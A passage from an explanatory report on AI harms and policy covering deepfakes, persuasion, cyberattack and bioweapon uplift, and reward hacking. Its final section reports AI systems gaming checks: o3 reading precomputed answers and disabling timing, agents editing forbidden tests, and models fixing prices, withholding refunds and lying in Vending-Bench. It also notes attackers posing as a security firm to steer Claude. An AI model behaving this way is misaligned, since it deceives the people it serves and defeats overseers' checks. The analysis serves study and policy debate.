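The EU had broader powers but acted no faster. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under that law, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, when an EU ban on nudifying tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. Her doubt is fair for the EU, which already had a law that applied, but the British regulator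 faced a gap in the law that enforcement couldn't fill.

### Political deception and persuasion

Reports of political deception tend to describe what the deceivers did rather than how it affected people. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said legitimate outlets had been publishing the stories. It is unknown how many readers believed them or changed their minds because of them.

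The largest experiment on how chatbots affect people's opinions found that they are persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

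The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The 2026 experiments suggest why the inaccuracy doesn't make them less persuasive. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of checkable claims in a conversation than to the number of true ones, and participants were only slightly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

In the same experiments, AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had prepared for hours. Much of the advantage came from volume, as the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

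When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect had worn off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A chatbot that argues with voters in the final week of a campaign could therefore matter more than one that does so months earlier.

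*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a smaller experiment, with 5,267 participants, which found no evidence that a chatbot persuaded people better than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. This is compatible with the result of the 2026 study, which compared typed conversations only with each other. For elections, the comparison with video is more relevant. Campaigns can already show a short video to millions of people who never asked to see it, whereas the participants in the 2026 study were paid and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

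The reach of a chatbot therefore limits its effect on an election:

average shift = share of voters who have the conversation × shift in each of them.

If 2% of voters, an invented figure, had such a conversation the day before an election and each moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point. If they had it many months earlier, the shift would be about 0.04 points. These points measure agreement with a policy, and people probably change their views on a policy more readily than their vote, but a quarter of a point could still decide a very close race.

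The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI on a large scale. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements, and Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often deepfaked, won his Senate race in Texas. These results suggest that the advertisements did not sway voters, as the headline of Javaid (2026) concludes (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

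It may be right, but election results can't establish it. A party that loses badly might have lost by more without its advertisements. The spending figure also doesn't measure deception, since a campaign can use AI to illustrate an honest message. And campaigns would have spent much of that money on attack advertisements anyway. Two weeks after the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

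### Why incident counts are both too low and too high

Legislators often turn to incident databases to learn how much harm AI does, but these collect only reported cases and miss a great deal. A fraud victim may be too ashamed to tell anyone, and a schoolgirl may not know that classmates are sharing a fake picture of her. People who never realize they were deceived can't report it.

The same databases can also overstate harm. The OECD's monitor works from news coverage and uses AI to write its summaries. Its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million of CCDH's images as non-consensual, although CCDH hadn't checked for consent. An entry from two days earlier, *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), covers the same scandal. A count of entries would include the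 scandal twice, and would give each entry the same weight as one about a single faked photograph reported in a local newspaper.

The two errors don't cancel out, because underreporting is worst for private harms such as fraud and sexual blackmail, while the press gives most attention to famous companies and politicians. A database can therefore make election deepfakes look more common, relative to scams against pensioners, than they really are. Year-to-year comparisons are risky too, because journalists write more about AI when the subject is in fashion. Such databases are useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur, but a random sample like CCDH's is far better for measuring how much harm there is, provided that people read its definitions.

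### Where the case for rules is strongest

Sexual images are the strongest of the three cases for regulation. The image itself is the harm, so the link from the software to the victim is short. The surge and fall in Grok's output also show that one product's design can greatly change how much of this abuse happens in public. Even if most of the adults in CCDH's sample had consented, which is hard to believe, hundreds of thousands of images would remain. This supports rules for companies that offer image generators, including a duty to stop the generators from undressing real people, but it has no bearing on whether governments should license chatbots that write text.

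Fraud probably costs victims more money than the other two combined, but AI's share of it is uncertain. Investigators could resolve much of that uncertainty by examining the recordings, messages and accounts in a random sample of complaints to determine whether the criminals used AI and whether the scam could have gone ahead without it. A second test would copy the accidental experiment with Grok. If a popular voice-cloning service started requiring proof of the speaker's consent, banks could check whether impersonation losses fell afterwards or whether thieves moved to another service.

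Political persuasion is the weakest case at present, despite the impressive experiments, because nobody has shown that AI changed the result of an election. A campaign could measure the effect by randomly assigning voters to a chatbot, its usual text messages or no contact, then comparing turnout and voting intentions close to election day. AI companies could publish how many people discuss politics with their chatbots and how often those chatbots argue for one side. If these numbers were large and the effects lasted until election day, the case for rules would be much stronger, particularly for rules on who may instruct a chatbot to persuade and whether it must tell voters whom it works for.

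## Whether AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier

An attack that shuts down hospitals, or a disease that someone releases on purpose, could hurt far more people than any scam. Of all the ways to misuse AI, these have the largest possible toll short of extinction. But people hacked computers and tried to make biological weapons long before chatbots existed. The case for AI rules therefore depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means at hand. As a ratio,

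uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it.

If 1 in 100 would-be attackers succeeds with a search engine, and 2 in 100 succeed with a chatbot as well, the chatbot's uplift is twofold. For hacking, as for fraud, this ratio leaves out how many targets an attacker can reach. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's investigators judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

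### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest way to test what a model can do is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the model attempts on its own. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work. The agencies still thought Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once a person had directed it and given it a way in.

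Researchers can run the same benchmark on every new model, which makes it good for tracking progress. But no human user takes part, so the score doesn't show whether a criminal could get the same performance from the model or how well the criminal would do without it.

Researchers can answer both questions with a randomised trial, in which they give AI to some people and not to others, then compare the results. Trials are slow and expensive, and companies have usually replaced the models by the time the results appear. To test dangerous skills, researchers also have to use harmless substitutes for the real task.

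Reports of real attacks provide evidence about actual criminals and victims, but they cover only attackers who were caught, and nobody can see how the same attacker would have done without AI.

### Attacks on real organisations

Most of the public evidence about hackers who use AI comes from Anthropic, which can see what customers ask its model, Claude, to do. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a hacker who had used the company's programming agent to steal data and extort money. The hacker attacked at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025).

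Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had told Claude it was a security firm testing defences. The group went after about 30 targets, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers got into some of the targets, including major technology companies, according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*. The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, so it doesn't show how many of the break-ins would have failed without Claude.

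Anthropic has since published a study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, based on the percentage in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's September 2026 report described individual operations in detail. The table compares three of them with the two cases from 2025.

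| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist (reported August 2025) | At least 17 | Stolen data and ransom demands |
| Chinese state-sponsored group (November 2025) | About 30 | Access to some, including large technology companies |
| Russian espionage group (September 2026) | More than 20 | Email records taken from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates (September 2026) | About 50 | Data or access gained at three or more |
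| Lone French-speaking activist (September 2026) | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

In the most striking case, an activist working alone ran Claude on access keys stolen from other customers and broke into a third of the political parties, media outlets and other organisations on the target list. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. CyberScoop says the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

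The hackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. But AI reduced the labour the attacks required. In one breach, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step.

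Readers have good reason to be cautious about these reports, because Anthropic selected the cases it considered most notable and sells the product whose power they illustrate. After the September report, The National (2026) quoted an anonymous user of X who complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is partly right, because outsiders can't read the hackers' conversations with Claude. But they can check some of the other evidence. Anthropic published technical traces that other security teams can look for, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. This evidence helps confirm that the attacks happened, but it doesn't show that the hackers needed AI to carry them out.

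The reports could also understate the problem. They leave out hackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, where no AI company monitors them. And none of the hackers in the September report used Anthropic's most capable models.

Nearly all the damage in these cases was stolen data. The ShinyHunters suspects came closest to physical harm when they claimed they could control the current in an energy company's home car chargers. The cases are strong evidence that AI helps people steal data on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about attacks that could kill.

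### What Moonshot's restraint achieved

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to make a new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to hackers by removing hacking-related material from its training while keeping general programming skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3.

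The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed fewer than 10 of the about 57 percentage points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with three flaws to try would fail on all three less than 1% of the time with the released model (0.19³ ≈ 0.7%). The cuts probably didn't remove more because breaking software takes much the same skills as writing it. Moonshot could probably have cut deeper, but only by making the model worse at programming.

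Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a lower score and publishing the comparison, but its promise was modest. The company aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's released model doesn't beat that score, though it would have without the curbs on its hacking ability.

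Under a standard like this, the least careful company sets the limit. If another developer released an open model that scored 95%, Moonshot could release one that scored 94% and keep its promise. The AI company Thinking Machines also asks whether a release would add risk beyond what existing open models pose, though it doesn't treat a favourable answer as enough on its own. Voluntary restraint can slow the spread of hacking ability, but a company that exercises it can't stop a competitor from raising the limit for everyone. The Chinese government doesn't seem content to rely on voluntary restraint. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

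Anthropic banned the account in every case in its report, but a ban cannot stop people from using an open model they have already downloaded. Outside developers can also modify the model, perhaps by training it on the kind of material Moonshot took out. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to carry out attacks when the British and American agencies asked it to.

People who download a model may still be unable to use it well. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* grants that the danger to computer networks is far more tangible than earlier fears about open models and biology, but argues that a proper assessment has to include the computing power and software needed to run a very large model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far too many for an ordinary laptop. The need for more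 powerful hardware will stop some amateurs but is unlikely to stop a state or a well-funded gang.

### The same skills in defenders' hands

A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it. OpenAI's agent Aardvark searches code for weaknesses and proposes repairs, and has already found previously unknown flaws in widely shared software. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own systems, including old ones that get little attention. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that automated tools for finding flaws have historically helped defenders more than attackers. A blanket ban on models looking for software flaws would take the tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

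But finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until someone installs the fix. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) has called on organisations to prepare. According to Lawfare, it did so because AI is shortening the time between discovering a weakness and using it in an attack, and because governments can no longer keep these abilities from hostile users.

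Attackers can also use AI to evade security software, as the Russian group did. This software works partly by recognising known malicious programs. When a security product detected one of the group's programs, the group's AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer recognised it. Each new detection used to delay attackers, and automation removes much of that delay.

Nobody has yet shown whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Researchers could find out by tracking, for a large sample of software flaws, how long organisations take to install a fix and how soon the first attack occurs. If attacks speed up more than fixes do, the case for giving defenders early access to new models would be stronger.

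### A trial with 153 novices

Hackers can practise on a computer, but making a biological weapon also takes skilled work with living material. Models score very well on written biology tests, but those scores may poorly predict what a beginner can do in a laboratory with their help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how beginners perform with that help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

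Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with isn't known to cause disease. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

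On the main measure, completing three core tasks, four of the 77 AI users succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. This narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059).
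- Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was 79.7% to 62.5%, which did meet the standard.
- AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the uplift for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It also suggests that these models are unlikely to provide a very large uplift, at least to novices.

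Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and those who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Models often gave wrong answers about which genetic material to order. A beginner may not notice such an error, which could be one reason high benchmark scores didn't lead to more success in the lab.

Too few participants completed the core tasks for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks.

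### Company thresholds and newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Anthropic agrees that Opus 4 was well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but says it can't give the same assurance about current models.

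Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how strictly to protect a model. The lower one covers help with existing chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one covers help with new kinds. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

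These judgements are consistent with the trial, because they concern later models and because a company that is unsure can treat a threshold as reached before anyone has measured a benefit to novices. They are weaker evidence than a trial in one respect, since the company that sells the model chooses the thresholds and decides whether the model has passed them.

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which biology researchers got around its regional restrictions to do work that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm or treat the cases as evidence that an attack is near. In one case, it judged that the help was mostly clerical because its filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models. In another, a platform for scientists sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. One company's caution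 does little good if another company's model answers the question, so there is an argument for common minimum safeguards if the answers turn out to be dangerous.

### What a decisive trial would look like

The null result doesn't rule out the biological risk, because the trial was small, used old models and tested only beginners. AI might help experts more, since a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Even a modest uplift could matter if many people tried. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people attempted an attack and 1% would succeed without AI. If AI multiplied their chance of success by 1.42, the expected number of successes would rise from 2 to nearly 3. AI might also persuade more people to try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

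The result also doesn't support any particular rule. Finding no significant effect doesn't justify licensing AI models, but it doesn't prove that they are safe enough to leave unregulated either. The most useful finding for policy may be that five beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet and a well-stocked laboratory. That strengthens Kapoor and Narayanan's case for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

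A better trial would use the most capable current models and compare three groups: one with only the internet, one with a model as companies sell it, and one with the same model stripped of its safeguards. It would include trained biologists as well as novices and would still use harmless substitutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The organisers should agree in advance how much uplift would justify action, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results.

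If the group with the stripped model was the only one to do much better than the internet group, that would support requiring safeguards and limiting the release of such models as open weights. If both AI groups did much better, the safeguards would be failing, and companies would need to restrict these abilities to users whose identity and purpose they had checked. If neither did, governments would get more protection from screening DNA orders than from restricting models.

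## Why AI systems pursue goals too literally

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for getting closer to the finish, but the researchers assumed that a program pursuing points would learn to race. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

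That program was far simpler than a current chatbot, and it had no notion of what a race is. But the researchers, who wanted a program that could race, made the common mistake of rewarding the score because it was easy to measure. Developers still train AI systems on proxies for what they want because the proxies are easy to measure.

### How training widens the gap

People usually want something that is hard to measure. A software company, for example, wants code that works for every customer. No developer can check that thousands of times a day, so the developer rewards a proxy, such as whether the code passes a set of automated tests. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers gets the same reward as code that solves the problem, so training reinforces both equally.

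The proxy often works well at first, because a weak model can pass more tests only by writing better code. It starts to fail when the search for high scores becomes thorough enough to find another way. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 finds a trick that earns full marks, and that attempts without the trick always score less. A developer who makes 10 attempts and keeps the best one will pick the trick about 1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Training is a much larger search, and it makes each successful trick more common in later attempts.

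In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI, Rogero (2026) describes a harmless example. Several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on some of the earlier models' answers, which made the habit stronger.

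A proxy can also fail when training involves no rewards. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The models had partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals with a lot of pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Developers often reward steps towards a goal, because a system that earns nothing until it succeeds has little to learn from. The boat's targets were a reward of this kind, and DeepMind (2020) explained that such a bonus can change which strategy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a mathematical example to show that even a small bonus may do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the goal earns 100 points but the system must then wait 1,000 turns before it can score again, while staying at a halfway point earns 5 points a turn. Going for the goal earns only about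 0.1 points a turn, so the best strategy is to stop halfway and never finish.

### Bad objectives, vague instructions and forbidden means

Over-literal behaviour can start with the developer or with the user. The boat's developers rewarded the wrong thing during training, so no user could have corrected the problem by asking more carefully.

Users can contribute to the problem by giving vague instructions. The concert-goer who told her agent to get tickets "whatever it takes" left it to work out what she would object to. A more careful request might have prevented the theft, and so might an agent that asked before using someone else's account.

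AI systems sometimes break clear instructions. A programmer might ask an agent to speed up a program without changing the tests, and the agent might edit them anyway. Better wording can't help, because the programmer had already ruled out that method. The likely cause is a flawed training objective, since a system rewarded for passing tests by any means may keep using those means after someone forbids them. The developer controls the training, so correcting the objective is up to them.

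### Why leaving something out can be costly

The boat's score left out progress around the course. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omissions like this do serious damage. In their mathematical model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of these features, and the machine keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

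One example is a content feed. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, variety and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the example requires that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and interaction quality. The table uses invented starting values.

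| | Revenue | Interaction | Variety | Well-being | System's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score keeps rising, but overall value peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting level. Someone watching only the score would have no reason to stop the system at the peak.

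The damage ends at 14.1 in this example because pushing variety or well-being below zero would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a harsher general result, which depends on two main conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one of the omitted features can become bad enough.

If both conditions hold, a machine that fully pursues any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. This happens whichever features the goal mentions and whichever optimisation method the machine uses.

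The proof doesn't show how soon the damage comes. Real systems have limited power, and companies change the systems' goals when they see something going wrong. The result is a good reason to worry about a powerful system that pursues a fixed target unattended, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot that summarises emails will cause such damage.

The same model suggests two remedies. The first is to build a machine that leaves everything its goal doesn't mention unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. This is difficult because nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone. The second is for people to review the results regularly, then revise the goal or switch the machine off. This works in the model if the machine wastes nothing, people choose the features they currently care about most, and the world changes slowly enough for them to react. People must also remain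 able to change the goal, which is an argument for rules that keep AI systems interruptible.

### How hard developers can push a proxy

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. Human feedback later became a standard part of training chatbots. But people can't rate every answer, so developers use another proxy, a reward model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model.

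Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimizes such a proxy too hard. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the large model scored them.

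The simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The true score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the starting model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement.

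With the illustrative values α = 2 and β = 0.25, the true score is 3 at d = 2. It peaks at d = α/2β = 4, where

R(4) = 4 × (2 − 0.25 × 4) = 4.

Beyond that point, answers that the proxy rates more highly are worse on average. At d = 8,

R(8) = 8 × (2 − 0.25 × 8) = 0,

so all the selection has achieved nothing, and pushing further makes the answers worse than those of the starting model.

These values make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic for best-of-n, which would need about 24 million answers per question to reach d = 4. True scores still rose and then fell in the experiments, which used at most 60,000 answers (a d of about 3.2). Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

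If the proxy's score were the true score plus random error, and the error varied as much as the true score, half of any gain on the proxy would be real and half would be luck. The true score would then rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it would keep rising. Its fall suggests that the proxy's errors are larger or more systematic than this, for instance on unusual answers that were rare in its training data.

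Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A language model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy score and its true score was nearly the same. In this experiment, harder optimisation widened the gap, while a bigger language model had little effect on it. But both models were tiny by current standards and could only write text, so neither could open the scoring program and change it.

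Later research supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a closely related formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Developers therefore can't use their formula to work out how much human feedback would be enough. The formula also describes agreement with another AI model, which was only a stand-in for what people want.

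### How often models cheat in tests

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes asking OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. Scoring software would time the program and compare its output with a correct answer. The model's code searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the part of the system that made the timing accurate.

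METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs across a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. The research tasks let the model see the whole scoring program, which may have made the program easier to exploit. METR thinks it may have missed many cases. It knows of only one human expert who cheated in a similar way on the same tasks, even though the experts had a financial incentive to score well. However, they also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

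METR also tested whether clearer instructions would help. It chose a task on which o3 often cheated, added a sentence or two to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 14 of 20 |

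With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. But o3 cheated in most runs even when METR had explicitly forbidden it, so vague wording does not explain the cheating. METR considered the cheating it saw fairly benign, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

Newer models still take shortcuts. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one METR test in February and March 2026. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known coding benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. The break-in at Hugging Face in July apparently began as an attempt to cheat on a test.

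These percentages don't show how often models cheat in general. Researchers often choose tasks on which cheating is possible, and Rogero's employer, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has reason to collect the most alarming results. The percentages also depend on what counts as cheating. Looking up a known solution defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but an employer might be glad if a programmer did it. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both behaviors were common, but they were severe in just under 2% of the sessions.

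Rewarding a model for cheating can also affect how it behaves elsewhere. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training with human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only by chatting with it could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

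### A vending machine business

AI systems given business goals pursue a different proxy, such as a bank balance. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It is told simply to maximise its bank balance, and its score is the final amount. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, when Opus 4.6 competed with machines run by other models, it agreed with a rival to charge $3 for water and skipped refunds it owed to customers.

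Most countries outlaw price-fixing, and most business owners would expect a manager to know that. But the instruction gave the model a vague goal with no limits, so the test can't show whether the model would have obeyed an explicit ban on collusion.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that more recent models differ widely. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that the prices it had paid its previous distributor were about a fifth lower than they really were.

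OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the most money, $15,515 on average, and never lied. So a model could score highly without lying, even though the test rewarded only profit. But OpenAI's next model in the test, GPT-6 Sol, did lie to suppliers, so customers can't assume that a company's newer models will behave as well as its older ones.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. The model may treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is acceptable. An owner who gave it real customers would still be wise to put the limits in writing and check the refunds.

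### Whether better understanding will solve the problem

Over-literal behaviour persists in better models, although many people expect it to fade as models improve. The AI that steered its boat in circles had no capacity to understand what its makers wanted, but a modern chatbot can explain in detail why circling would miss the point of a race. If misunderstanding were the cause, better models should have nearly eliminated the problem.

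METR's experiments are strong evidence that misunderstanding the user explains only part of the problem. After o3 produced its plan for the fake fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

A model can know what someone meant without having been trained to do it. If cheating earns a high score in training, training strengthens cheating, whether or not the model could have recognised it. Better understanding can even help a model cheat, because a model that knows both what the user wants and what the tests check can more easily find where they differ. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, studied this by training o3 further to change its assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program preferred.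 Rogero reports that when the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

The optimists are right that a model's understanding of what people want makes the problem easier to fix. Nobody could have told the boat to race properly, but a developer can train a model to act on that understanding. Companies also have a commercial reason to do so, since customers dislike software that only appears to work. Opus 5.5's refusals to collude may result from such training.

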